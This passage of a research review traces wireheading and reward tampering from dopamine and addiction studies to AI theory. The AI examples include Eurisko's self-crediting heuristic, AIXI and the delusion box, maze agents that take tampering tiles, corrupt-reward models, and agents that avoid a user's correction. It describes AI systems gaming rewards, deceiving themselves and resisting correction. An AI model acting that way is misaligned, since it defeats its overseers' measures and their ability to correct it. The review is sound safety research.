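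Human evidence also suggests that extra dopamine is only part of the cause. Drugs that replace or imitate dopamine can produce addiction-like behaviour in people with Parkinson's disease, perhaps because a dose that suits the parts of the brain most depleted of dopamine is too high for others. *Parkinson's disease under dopamine replacement therapy as a human framework*, a 2026 review, notes that people who take these drugs for restless legs syndrome can develop the same problems, but less often, so the disease itself must contribute.

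Later learning can also affect what a person becomes fixed on. Robinson and Berridge describe a woman with Parkinson's disease who received brain stimulation and a dopamine drug. In the first weeks she was euphoric and in love with two neurologists, and she tried to kiss people. Over time the effect narrowed to a persistent shopping addiction.

### Habit and disturbed balance

Redish's model explains compulsion by an inflated value, whereas Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins (2005), in *Neural systems of reinforcement for drug addiction*, explain it as a habit that is no longer under control. A goal-directed action depends on what outcome the animal expects and whether it wants that outcome now. A habit is a response that a situation triggers because the response was rewarded there in the past. Experimenters can tell the two apart by making the outcome worthless, for example by making a food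 cause nausea, and seeing whether the animal still works for it. The planning robot and the learning robot differed in much the same way once a covered sensor no longer produced reward.

Everitt and Robbins proposed that, as drug use becomes compulsive, control passes from the prefrontal cortex to the striatum, and within the striatum from its lower part to its upper part. This habit account would explain why some people keep using a drug they no longer enjoy. It explains less well how they obtain the drug, since Redish pointed out that addicts find drugs in very flexible ways, which a fixed response to a familiar situation would not allow. The mouse experiments also fit poorly with the habit account, because persistence went with a stronger signal from a decision-making region of the cortex, rather than a weaker one. However, those mice only had to press a lever to trigger the laser, and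 taking a drug that is at hand may depend on different processes from seeking one out.

In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin (2014) model an animal as having a set point for each internal quantity, such as blood sugar or temperature. In their theory, the animal's drive measures how far its body is from those set points, and reward is the amount by which an outcome reduces the drive.

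Suppose, for example, that the drive is the square of the shortfall in one nutrient and that an animal is four units short. Its drive is 16. One unit of food reduces the shortfall to three and the drive to 9, so the reward is 7. The next three units are worth 5, 3 and 1, and a fifth would take the animal past its set point and be worth −1. Food becomes less rewarding as the animal fills up, and eventually it is better to stop. Keramati and Gutkin proved that in their model an animal that seeks reward also keeps its body stable.

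With other colleagues, they applied this to drugs in *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (2017). In that model, cocaine quickly brings the user closer to a set point, but long-term use slowly moves the set point away. If the set point in the example rose by two units, an animal that had just satisfied its need would have a drive of 4 again without any change in its body. Users would then need more of the drug to reach the same state. The model reproduces how rats increase their intake over time, and experiments supported some of its new predictions.

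Rats also regulate how much cocaine they take, tending to wait until dopamine falls below a certain level before taking the next dose. The homeostatic account explains this better than Redish's original model, which doesn't include satiety. It is less clear how a shifted set point would explain why some mice endure shocks and others give up. These accounts may describe different stages or aspects of the same condition, and Redish expected addiction to involve transitions between several learning processes.

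### What dopamine signals

These models draw on a disputed theory of dopamine. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) write in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* that the resemblance between dopamine activity and prediction errors is probably one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. The resemblance is clearest in cells that run from the midbrain's ventral tegmental area to the nucleus accumbens, part of the lower striatum. Many other dopamine cells behave differently, and even the typical ones do things that the 1997 model did not predict.

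Defenders can explain some of these findings by adjusting the model. In 2013, researchers found that dopamine rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, even though there should be no prediction error under the original model. The error signal would rise this way if the estimated value climbed ever more steeply near the goal. Dopamine cells also respond when an animal gets a different reward from the one it expected, even if the two are about equally large. Several groups have proposed that different cells track errors in different features, so that the brain learns many values in parallel.

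Other findings led researchers to propose replacements for the prediction-error theory. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argued that animals learn by looking back from a reward to find its cause. In their theory, a cue is a likely cause if it precedes the reward more often than expected by chance. They ran eight tests designed to distinguish their theory from the prediction-error theory, and reported that the results favoured theirs in every animal.

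*Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (Coddington, Lindo and Dudman, 2023) proposed that dopamine sets how fast an animal learns from its own actions and is not itself the prediction error. The size of a mouse's early dopamine responses to reward was related to the behaviour it went on to learn, but not to how its brain came to value the cue. Weixing Pan, from the same laboratory, and colleagues found that stimulating dopamine neurons at the time of a reward could make mice seek it. Stimulating them in place of the cue did not, even though a trained animal's dopamine neurons normally fire at the cue.

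Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) replied directly to Jeong and colleagues in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They taught mice that a smell predicted a reward, then gave them extra rewards between trials. When the extra rewards came without warning, both the mice's anticipation and their dopamine response to the smell declined. When another smell came before the extra rewards as a warning, neither declined. The causal theory could not explain this difference, but a temporal-difference model could if it represented the time between trials in a suitable way. That condition is a weakness, because a theory becomes harder to refute when it can fit new results by changing its assumptions about what an animal keeps track of.

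*The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine*, a 2025 review, argues that dopamine's main role is in learning, ahead of its more immediate effects on behaviour. *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors*, another review from that year, discusses errors that teach animals about more than value. Dudhabhate and Costa think the field is probably moving toward a new framework, in which the temporal-difference theory will be either much improved or abandoned. Most of the proposals still treat dopamine as guiding learning, and none of those described here returns to the older idea that dopamine is simply the reward.

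### The comparison with artificial agents

In the 1997 model, dopamine neurons receive information about reward from elsewhere in the brain and combine it with predictions to produce the error. A robot that covers its sensor changes the reward signal, r, but its learning still works normally and stops once its estimate is accurate. A laser aimed at dopamine neurons changes the error itself, so the estimate may never settle. The closest equivalent in software would be an agent that altered the update step of its own training. Stimulation experiments are therefore better evidence about what happens when the learning process is corrupted than about what a reward maximiser would choose.

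The comparison is weaker for the reward function. An artificial agent's reward function is usually a fixed program, and the robot's second hour under the cloth earns exactly as much reward as the first. In animals, as Schultz and colleagues noted, the value of a stimulus depends on the animal's internal state and past experience. Schultz (2013), in *Updating dopamine reward signals*, adds that dopamine cells encode subjective rather than physical value. Dudhabhate and Costa cite an experiment in which devaluing a particular reward immediately reduced the dopamine response to it. Such satiation normally keeps an animal from pursuing one reward for too long. Direct stimulation can bypass it, as with Olds's rat that pressed a lever for 26 hours. In that respect, a rat with an electrode is more like an artificial agent than an ordinary rat is.

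Animals also have many drives, whereas a standard reinforcement learning agent maximises a single number. Schultz and colleagues warned that a single error signal could teach an animal the wrong behaviour, such as approaching food when it is thirsty, and they thought other parts of the brain must distinguish between rewards. Competing needs may help explain why some animals leave the lever. Half of Rossi and Stutz's rats kept working for food and water, and ten of the 34 mice gave up the laser to avoid shocks. An artificial agent has no competing reason to stop unless its designers include one in the reward.

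It is also unclear whether anything in a person corresponds to the reward that an ideal agent maximises. The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, points out that in the standard theory reward both updates the agent's estimates and is what the agent tries to obtain. If people's goal were the signal itself, the best life would be spent pressing a button that produced it, yet people regard such behaviour as pathological and can resist it on reflection. De Font-Reaulx proposes that reward signals are evidence about what is valuable, much as signals from the eye are evidence about distance. A rational agent that treated reward this way would not wirehead, because it would know that a signal it had produced itself was misleading, just as a person can discount an optical illusion.

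That conclusion holds only if the agent can correct for the misleading signal. De Font-Reaulx acknowledges that simple learning from a systematically misleading signal, such as sweetness as a sign of healthy food, will not lead to the right values. Knowing where a signal comes from is not always enough either. The woman with the thalamic electrode knew that her stimulator caused the sensations but still demanded it back.

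## The theory of the ideal reward maximiser, 2008 to 2012

Around 1980, Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat built at Stanford University, found a shortcut to a high score. Unlike the lever in the rat experiments, nobody had set up this shortcut in advance. Lenat built Eurisko to discover new concepts in fields such as mathematics and circuit design. It also invented new heuristics, or rules of thumb, for making further discoveries, and it scored the worth of every concept and heuristic, up to 1,000.

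One of the first heuristics Eurisko invented, H59, quickly reached a score of 999. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat recalls examining it excitedly and not understanding at first what it did so well. Whenever Eurisko made a conjecture with a high score, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. It did nothing useful, according to Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984). Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually moved a small part of the code to a protected level that the rest of the program could not modify.

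*Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2014) quotes Lenat on a second failure. When Lenat left Eurisko running overnight, he often found in the morning that it had stopped working. It had changed its own standards so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, and it avoided errors by doing nothing.

Both failures were reward tampering. H59 falsified the records that Eurisko used to assign credit, and the second failure changed the standard itself. Eurisko generated variations on its heuristics and favoured those that scored well, so it would favour a heuristic that happened to credit itself. Neither failure therefore shows that any part of the program planned for a high score. The theory that followed was about systems that do plan, by predicting the consequences of their actions and choosing the action that leads to the highest score.

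### Protecting the measure or counterfeiting it

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would protect their measures of success from modification and corruption. He described such a measure as a utility function, which scores each possible outcome by how desirable it is.

He set out the reasoning in a talk published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). A system that can rewrite its own code has a reason to remove inconsistencies from its preferences, because they waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever without being better off. A theorem in economics shows that an agent without such flaws acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The system would also guard this function, because changing it would redirect all its later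 actions. If an arsonist gave a book-loving agent the goal of burning books, the agent would destroy what it had valued.

Omohundro allowed for three unusual exceptions to the rule that agents will preserve their utility functions. A utility function might refer to its own stored copy, for example by valuing the time during which that copy has the value zero. A large function might take up so much storage that deleting unused parts would be worthwhile. And an agent in a conflict might give itself a desire for revenge even to its own detriment, then reveal that desire to deter attackers.

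He thought that wireheading depended on what the utility function measured. A chess robot might count its wins in an internal register. If its utility were the number in the register, it could increase that number without playing chess, but this would gain it nothing if its utility depended on games actually won.

Yampolskiy, drawing on Omohundro, compares wireheading to counterfeiting money and to hacking a school's computers to change grades. In both cases, someone obtains the measure without producing what it is meant to measure. The comparison is loose, because a counterfeiter wants money for what it can buy, while a wireheading robot has no further use for the number in its reward register.

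*AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's paper, says his argument relies on the key assumption that AI systems will try to re-express their goals as a utility function. It objects that some people have no desire to improve themselves in Omohundro's sense, and that he gives no real evidence that AI systems would be different. Even if he is right that AI systems face pressure toward consistency, that pressure does not determine which utility function a system would end up with. A robot that consistently maximises its register is as free of circular preferences as one that consistently tries to win at chess.

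### AIXI

Much of the later theory concerns AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal reinforcement learning agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI has unlimited computing power and starts with almost no assumptions about its environment. It treats the environment as an unknown computer program that takes in actions and puts out observations and rewards. At each step, it considers every program that would have produced exactly what it has experienced so far, and gives shorter programs more weight. It then scores each policy π by the reward it can expect:

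V(π) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × (rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₘ)

The sum runs over all remaining programs q, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. The terms in brackets are the rewards that q would produce from the present step t to a final step m if the agent followed π. AIXI takes the first action of the policy with the highest score, observes what happens, discards the programs that predicted something else, and repeats the calculation.

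Suppose only two programs remain, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter one gets 2³ = 8 times as much weight. If it predicts a reward of 1 for pulling the left lever and 0 for the right, and the longer one predicts the reverse, AIXI pulls the left. If the longer program instead predicts a reward of 10 for the right lever, AIXI pulls the right, since 10 × 1 is more than 1 × 8.

No computer can carry out the full calculation, so AIXI is a theoretical limit that real programs can only approximate. The formula places the agent outside its environment, where nothing can alter its code. But the rewards still come from the environment, and the formula does not distinguish between ways of obtaining them. *Delusion Box*, a short reference article, notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

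### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau worked out what agents modelled on AIXI would do if they could rewrite their own observations. They called the mechanism for this a delusion box. At each step, the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a small program to the box. The world responds with an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. The cloth over the cleaning robot's sensor is a crude delusion box that can produce only one false observation.

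They compared four agents that plan in the same way but have different aims.

| Agent | What it tries to maximise | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward contained in its observations | Sets every reward to 1, the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | How soon it reaches a goal, judging by its observations | Shows itself that it has reached the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Feeds itself a predictable sequence |
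| Knowledge-seeking | How many possible environments its observations rule out | Avoids using it consistently |

The reward-seeking agent can prefer to try using a box even when it is not certain that it has one. Let p be the probability it assigns to having a box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if it has a box but leaves it alone. Trying to use the box gives an average reward of at least p, because the agent gets 1 if the box exists and no less than 0 if it does not. Leaving the box alone gives at most p × r̄ + (1 − p) × 1, which assumes that the agent would earn full reward if there were no box. Trying to use the box is therefore better whenever p is above 1/(2 − r̄). An agent with an r̄ of 0.5 will try to use the box by the time p passes two-thirds, and an agent with an r̄ of 0.9 will try by the time p passes 91 percent.

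For the goal-seeking agent, each step of delay halves the value of success. Suppose the box could make the goal appear achieved within two steps, while actually achieving it would take ten. By Ring and Orseau's argument, the agent would use the box even if it thought there was only a 1 in 256 chance of having one, since 2² ÷ 2¹⁰ = 1/256. This agent has no reward signal, so removing the reward signal is not enough to prevent self-deception. The agent uses the box because its designers defined the goal in terms of what it observes.

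The prediction-seeking agent would make many mistakes while learning to predict a complicated world. It would make fewer mistakes learning that it has a box, and could then use the box to give itself a sequence that it always predicts correctly. The knowledge-seeking agent, which has the opposite aim, can't learn about the world behind the box from observations that it wrote itself, so using the box all the time would stop it from learning.

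Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for a general AI. Their argument covers an agent that plans with full knowledge of its environment, and they expected one that had to learn about its environment to behave similarly. Such an agent would leave the dirt sensor uncovered, but it would have no particular reason to clean the floor. In *AIXIjs*, two knowledge-seeking agents that sought unpredictable observations became fixated on random noise and did not explore their maze, while a third, which measured learning differently, explored normally.

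Among the agents that use the box, the reward-seeking agent only has to overwrite the reward and can leave the rest of each observation intact. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, so they can no longer see the world.

This difference matters in the second half of the paper, where the agent's code is part of the environment and events can change it. In Ring and Orseau's simple case, the agent either keeps its original code or becomes a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets its box to output 0. With its original code, the agent can give itself a reward of 1 at every step, but as a simpleton it gets nothing. Maximising reward therefore means preserving its code, so the ideal reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. It can still foresee threats, whereas a goal-seeking agent might first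 have to find safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The equivalence is exact only in this case, but it figures in arguments about whether such an agent would be dangerous.

### A tile worth 10¹⁶

*AIXIjs* demonstrates wireheading in a small maze. An approximation of AIXI searches the maze for a reward dispenser. A blue tile in the maze lets the agent modify its sensors so that every later reward reads about 10¹⁶, the largest number the software can safely use. The agent plans six steps ahead, so it looks for the dispenser until the blue tile comes within that range, then goes straight to the tile. After that, every action earns the same reward, and the agent stops looking for the dispenser.

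Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, extended the demonstration with tiles that tampered with other parts of the process. One replaced the reward function so that every state earned the maximum. Two others changed the agent's observations so that it seemed to be surrounded by reward dispensers wherever it went. The agent used all three. In mazes between 7 and 20 squares wide, agents with limited planning sometimes failed to use the tiles, while those that planned far enough ahead used them consistently.

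The designers put the tiles there, and the agent's planner could evidently predict the tiles' effects. The experiments therefore confirm what a reward maximiser does when it knows about a tampering action, but they are not evidence about how an agent would discover one.

### Judging outcomes by a model of the world

Three of Ring and Orseau's agents use the box because they score their own observations. Daniel Dewey in 2011 and Hibbard in 2012 proposed agents that would score the state of the world instead. Hibbard's agent builds a model of the world from its observations and applies a "model-based" utility function to that model. He gave examples of such agents that choose not to delude themselves.

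Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, compare a reward agent with a utility agent in the simple case of a single action. In slightly simplified notation, the two agents value an action a as follows:

Reward agent: Σ P(s | a) × P(r | s) × r

Utility agent: Σ P(s | a) × u(s)

P(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, P(r | s) is the probability of receiving reward r in that state, and u(s) is the state's utility. The first formula sums over all states and rewards. The second sums over all states and does not include the reward.

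Suppose a cleaning robot has a 90 percent chance of ending up with a clean floor if it cleans, and a 10 percent chance if it covers its sensor. A clean floor has a utility of 1 and a dirty floor 0. The reward is 1 whenever the sensor reports a clean floor, which it always does when covered. A reward agent values cleaning at 0.9 and covering the sensor at 1, so it covers the sensor. A utility agent values them at 0.9 and 0.1, so it cleans. It can predict that the covered sensor would report a clean floor, but its utility depends only on whether the floor is clean.

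The same calculation shows why the utility agent would not rewrite its utility function. Suppose it could adopt a new function that assigned 100 to every state. It predicts that it would then have no reason to clean, which would leave a 10 percent chance of a clean floor. Under its present function, that future is worth 0.1, while keeping the function and cleaning is worth 0.9. The 100 doesn't count because the agent judges every future by the function it has now. An agent that judged each future by the function it would have at that time would make the change. For the same reason, the utility agent would also have a reason to keep a function that its designers had got wrong.

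Hibbard applies this reasoning to his own refusal to take methamphetamine. He predicts that addiction would make him stop valuing his health and his relationship with his wife, and he judges that outcome by what he values now. Everitt and Hutter similarly cite the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person the most pleasant delusions while making them useless to the outside world. A reward agent would enter the machine, but a utility agent would not.

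### Specifying the function and trusting the model

Reward has a practical advantage over utility because designers can reward an agent according to how satisfied they are, without defining what satisfies them. A utility function has to define the desired state in terms that match the agent's model. Everitt and Hutter point out that this is difficult for a vague aim such as making people happy, and may be very hard if the model is a neural network whose internal representations the designers cannot interpret. Yampolskiy adds that an agent might learn something that completely changes how it represents the world, and the old utility function might then no longer apply.

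Dewey proposed value learning, in which the agent treats the right utility function as unknown, learns about it from observations, and tries to bring about states that score well on it. The designers would then have to specify how observations count as evidence for each function, and this can bring the original problem back. Everitt and Hutter show that, in straightforward versions, the agent may have an incentive to alter its observations so that they support a function that is easier to satisfy. For example, a robot unsure whether its owner wants clean floors or merely quiet could arrange to see evidence that the owner wants quiet. Later designs, including Everitt and Hutter's own, are meant to remove this incentive.

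An agent that relies on a world model can also go wrong if the model is inaccurate. Hibbard accepts this but replies that such an agent would have serious failures much simpler than wireheading. For instance, if it mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, it might shoot itself while trying to dry its hair. This reply addresses models that are generally poor, but is less reassuring about a model that is accurate in nearly every respect but wrong about the one thing the utility function measures.

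Majha and colleagues considered agents that deliberately interfere with their own model. If a cleaning robot earns reward for believing that a room is tidy, it might edit the memory that stores this belief, or replace the routine that updates its beliefs. They were unsure whether the problem would remain if the robot updated its beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes.

Their objection applies to Hibbard's agent if the agent tries to maximise a score that it will compute later from the beliefs it has then. That score is a reward signal, and a false belief would raise it. The objection does not apply if the agent evaluates its plans by using its present model to predict the state of the floor. It then gains nothing by planning to deceive itself, because its present model predicts that the floor will be dirty. The utility formula above describes this second agent, but an engineer would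 be building the first if they had a program compute a score from its model at each step and then trained it to maximise that score.

### What the results depend on

The most important assumption is that the agent maximises only reward. AIXI does this by definition, so it would use a delusion box, but a trained network may not learn to pursue an equivalent objective.

An agent with unlimited computation considers every option. The maze experiments show that an agent with limited computation will also tamper if the opportunity is close enough for its planner to find, but may otherwise miss it.

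The agent also needs a tampering action that it believes will work. Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored enough to be as confident as necessary that the delusion box exists. An agent like AIXI might never become that confident if its initial beliefs discourage exploration. In one *AIXIjs* experiment, the agent began almost certain that the squares around it were traps where it would lose 5 points per step forever. It would lose only 1 point per step by waiting in the corner, so it never moved and never learned that there were no traps. An agent with similar beliefs about a delusion box would not use it.

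Designers can also try to make tampering impossible, as Lenat did with his protected code. Yampolskiy thought this would probably work for early systems, but that a superintelligent one would likely break the protection, get help from a third party or influence its designers. He concluded that wireheading remained unsolved for self-improving systems above a certain level of capability, although many people expected such systems to choose not to wirehead. Omohundro likewise expected an intelligent system to treat any barrier to its goals as a problem to solve. Both arguments are about a system that already has a reason to get past the barrier. They give no reason to expect this of a utility agent, which would gain nothing from a false reward.

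## Formal models and designs to remove the incentive, 2016 to 2025

From 2016 on, researchers, many at DeepMind and the Australian National University, looked for designs that would keep the convenience of reward without giving an agent more incentive to tamper than a utility agent has.

### Reward as evidence about a goal

In 2016, Everitt and Hutter proposed value reinforcement learning, a form of Dewey's value learning in which the reward signal is the evidence about the right utility function.

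The model covers one action and one reward. The agent acts, and the world ends up in state s. A person or program that knows the true utility function u* gives the state a score, ř = u*(s). The agent receives r = d(ř), where d is the effect of its sensors on the score in that state. Intact sensors leave ř unchanged, but if the agent has fixed its sensor at 1, it receives a reward of 1 whatever the score.

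This agent can still gain by altering its evidence. In one of Everitt and Hutter's examples, a chess agent can either stay in a neutral position or lose. It thinks two utility functions are possible. A loss is worth −1 under the first, which has a probability of 2/3, and 1 under the second, while the neutral position is worth 0 under both. If the agent loses with its sensor fixed at 1, it will see a reward of 1, which only the second function could explain, and conclude that losing was worth 1. This is better than 0, so it tampers with the sensor and loses on purpose. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without a further constraint, such an agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward agent would.

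The added constraint compares two of the agent's predictions. B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will observe reward r in state s. C(r | s) is the probability that the true utility of s is r, given the agent's beliefs about utility functions. The agent may take an action only if the two are equal for every reward and for every state the action might lead to. If the chess agent loses with its sensor fixed at 1, it is certain to observe a 1, but the probability that a loss is really worth 1 is only 1/3, so the agent may not take this action. It may lose without changing the sensor, but that has an expected value of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it stays in the neutral position.

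For the actions that remain, the value formula reduces to

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)

The sum runs over all states and utility functions, and the observed reward no longer appears. The agent can still learn from the rewards it receives, but it cannot choose an action to shift its beliefs in a particular direction. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a fridge for milk, where seeing the milk should change a person's belief about whether there is any, but deciding to look should not.

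The design was tested in a simulation with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor conditions. An ordinary reward agent always chose a sensor that read 3, the maximum. Under most settings, the constraint limited the new agent to states with intact sensors.

The main advantage is that designers do not have to list the actions that count as tampering. But they must give the agent initial beliefs about utility functions, and those beliefs must match its reward predictions whenever its sensors are intact. Everitt and Hutter left open how to do this reliably. In the simulation, they could work out the right beliefs about ten utility functions from two states where they knew the sensors were intact, but a realistic task would involve far more possible functions. Their proof also covers only a single action.

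The constraint can catch only tampering that the agent foresees, because it compares two of the agent's own predictions. If a sensor fails in a way the agent does not expect, the two predictions will agree and both may be wrong. The design also assumes that the agent plans with explicit probabilities, which neural networks trained by trial and error do not normally do.

### States that misreport their own reward

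Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied agents that do not know where their reward signal is wrong. They began with a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. To this they added a true reward Ṙ(s) for each state and a corruption function C that can change it:

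R̂(s) = C(s, Ṙ(s))

In a Corrupt Reward Markov Decision Process (CRMDP), the agent observes a reward R̂(s), but its designers care about the true reward Ṙ(s). All rewards lie between 0 and 1. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so a state with a true reward of 0 gives an observed reward of 1. The definition also covers the CoastRunners boat, whose points overstated how well it was racing, so "corruption" here includes reward hacking as well as tampering.

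Everitt and colleagues measure performance by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than the best policy for its environment. Their first theorem says that if the true reward and the corruption could be anything at all, then every policy π satisfies

worst-case regret of π ≥ ½ × the highest worst-case regret of any policy

To see why, suppose the shower reads 1 and the kitchen reads 0. Both readings may be correct, or both may be reversed. A robot that always stays in the shower loses nothing in the first case and 1 per step in the second. If it divides its time equally, it loses ½ per step in either case. No strategy guarantees a smaller loss, because the robot would observe the same rewards in both cases. The proof likewise pairs each possible environment with a mirror image that produces identical observations.

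To avoid this result, Everitt and colleagues assume that some states, such as those in the laboratory, are known to be safe and that at most q of the others are corrupt. These assumptions aren't enough to protect an agent that maximises observed reward, or even one that treats observed reward only as evidence of true reward. In some cases with at most two corrupt states, both agents have a regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, the regret is 0.99 out of a possible 1. The second agent fails because it can't find out which states are corrupt, so it settles on the state whose reading looks most promising, which may be a corrupt one. Proposals to treat reward as evidence, including value reinforcement learning, therefore need some way to check the evidence.

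One partial remedy is for the agent to maximise less strictly. Jessica Taylor had proposed quantilisation, in which an agent chooses at random among options that are good enough. In the simplest version here, the agent visits every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. If plenty of states have high rewards, the best threshold keeps regret per step to at most

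1 − (1 − √(q/N))²

where N is the number of states. Suppose one state in 1,000 is corrupt. The threshold is then about 0.968, and at least 32 states pass it. The agent has at most a 1 in 32 chance of choosing the corrupt state, and otherwise gets at least 0.968 per step, so its regret is no more than about 0.06. Randomness helps because corrupt states attract a maximiser. If the shower gives the highest reading in the house, a maximiser will always go there, while a quantiliser will usually end up somewhere else.

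The researchers tried this in a grid of 25 tiles, with up to four goal tiles worth 0.9 each and one corrupt tile that showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns a value estimate for every action in every state, got stuck on the corrupt tile. With four goal tiles, its average observed reward was 0.92, but its average true reward was 0.01. A quantiliser with a threshold of 0.8 had the same average observed reward and an average true reward of 0.77, though its results varied greatly between runs because it still picked the corrupt tile in some of them. With one goal tile, the best of three thresholds gave an average true reward of 0.38.

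Quantilisation works poorly if good states are rare or if tampering yields so much more reward than doing the task that the threshold has to be very low. The simple version also requires that the agent can visit every state and stay in any of them. Everitt and colleagues describe their method as extremely inefficient in its use of data, memory and computation, so it is a theoretical result about small environments, not a way to train a large model.

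The paper's other remedy is to let the agent learn about a state while in a different one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot can learn how good the shower is only by standing in it, where its sensor is faulty. If it could ask someone in the kitchen about the shower, it would get a report unaffected by the fault. The paper proves that an agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each state from a safe state or from more than 2q different states. With one corrupt state, reports from three different states are enough, because at most one can be wrong and the majority will be right.

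This works for faults that depend on where the agent is, but not when every report contains the same mistake, for instance because everyone reporting misjudges the same situation. The model also assumes that corruption stays fixed, so it does not cover an agent that builds a delusion box around itself and carries the corruption with it.

### Rocks, diamonds and correction

In the 2021 version of their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues examine which parts of the reward process an agent has reason to influence. They use causal influence diagrams, in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it tries to maximise, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from one item to another means the first can affect the second. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

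An agent can have an instrumental goal of influencing something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a quantity it maximises. For an ordinary reward agent that can reach its own reward function, one such chain is

action → reward function at the next step → reward at the next step

The diagram rules out the incentive if no chain exists, but the agent may lack the incentive even if one does, because an arrow shows only that an effect is possible.

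The paper's main example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two parameters, each +1 or −1, set the rewards for rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function starts out wrong, with rocks at +1 and diamonds at −1. The user corrects it if the agent walks past. The agent can flip either parameter itself by standing on a particular tile.

Suppose two rocks and one diamond are in the goal area. The reward is 2 − 1 = 1 under the initial reward function and 1 − 2 = −1 under the one the user wants. If the agent sets both parameters to +1, the reward is 3. An ordinary reward agent therefore does best by changing the parameters and collecting everything.

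Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested a way to avoid this in 2007, for programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. The agent scores each imagined future by its current reward function, as a utility agent does with its utility function. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation. Setting both parameters to +1 no longer raises a plan's score, because the current function still counts diamonds as −1.

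The agent could still have a reason to resist correction. If its present reward function gives more reward for rocks and it foresees that correction would make it gather diamonds, it will avoid the user. Omohundro had expected agents to protect their goals for this reason. An agent that plans as if it would always keep its present reward function has no incentive to avoid the user. It passes the user on its way to the rocks, and switches to diamonds once the user has corrected it.

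Two other designs are meant to let the agent learn the intended function without being able to influence what it learns. A direct learner treats the intended function as an unknown fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it. A counterfactual learner works out which function the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, and maximises that function. The paper describes how each type of agent would behave in the grid under its best policy.

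| Agent | What it does in the grid | How it responds to correction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward agent | Sets both parameters to +1 and gathers rocks and diamonds | Avoids or undoes it if that earns more reward |
| Uses its current function and foresees changes to it | Avoids the user and gathers rocks | Resists it |
| Uses its current function and ignores future changes | Passes the user and gathers diamonds | Accepts it, but does not seek it |
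| Direct learner | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then gathers diamonds | Seeks it, but ignores it if it seems uninformative |
| Counterfactual learner | Predicts that the user would have chosen diamonds and gathers them | May ignore a correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy |

An agent that seeks correction is not necessarily safer than one that accepts it. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent eager for information might forcefully interrogate its user. A direct learner also depends on its designers' assumptions about how feedback relates to what the user wants, and if those assumptions are wrong, it may dismiss a correction it should follow. An agent that ignores future changes is easier to correct, but for the same reason it won't protect its reward function from accidental damage.

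One condition of these guarantees is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people or other programs could read the reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent would cooperate.

Scoring plans by the current reward function does not stop the agent from tampering with the function's inputs. In a second version of the grid, the agent sees only nearby tiles and can add fake diamonds to its view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. It gets the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area. The reward function never changes, so using the current one makes no difference.

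For this problem, Everitt and colleagues favour Hibbard's approach of basing reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. They add that the reward function must interpret those beliefs correctly, even after further training. One version of a model might record 90 percent confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version might record the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first version would reward the opposite of what it should when used with the later one. An agent that foresaw this would have a reason to stop its model from changing, but an agent that ignored future changes would not.

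Everitt and colleagues use the diagrams to show what would help an agent achieve a given objective, and say explicitly that they do not address whether training will produce an agent with that objective. They cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally ignore future changes to the reward function, while some versions of SARSA, a related algorithm, may take them into account. Their paper includes pseudocode for its designs but no experiments with trained networks.

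### Rating an action the agent did not take

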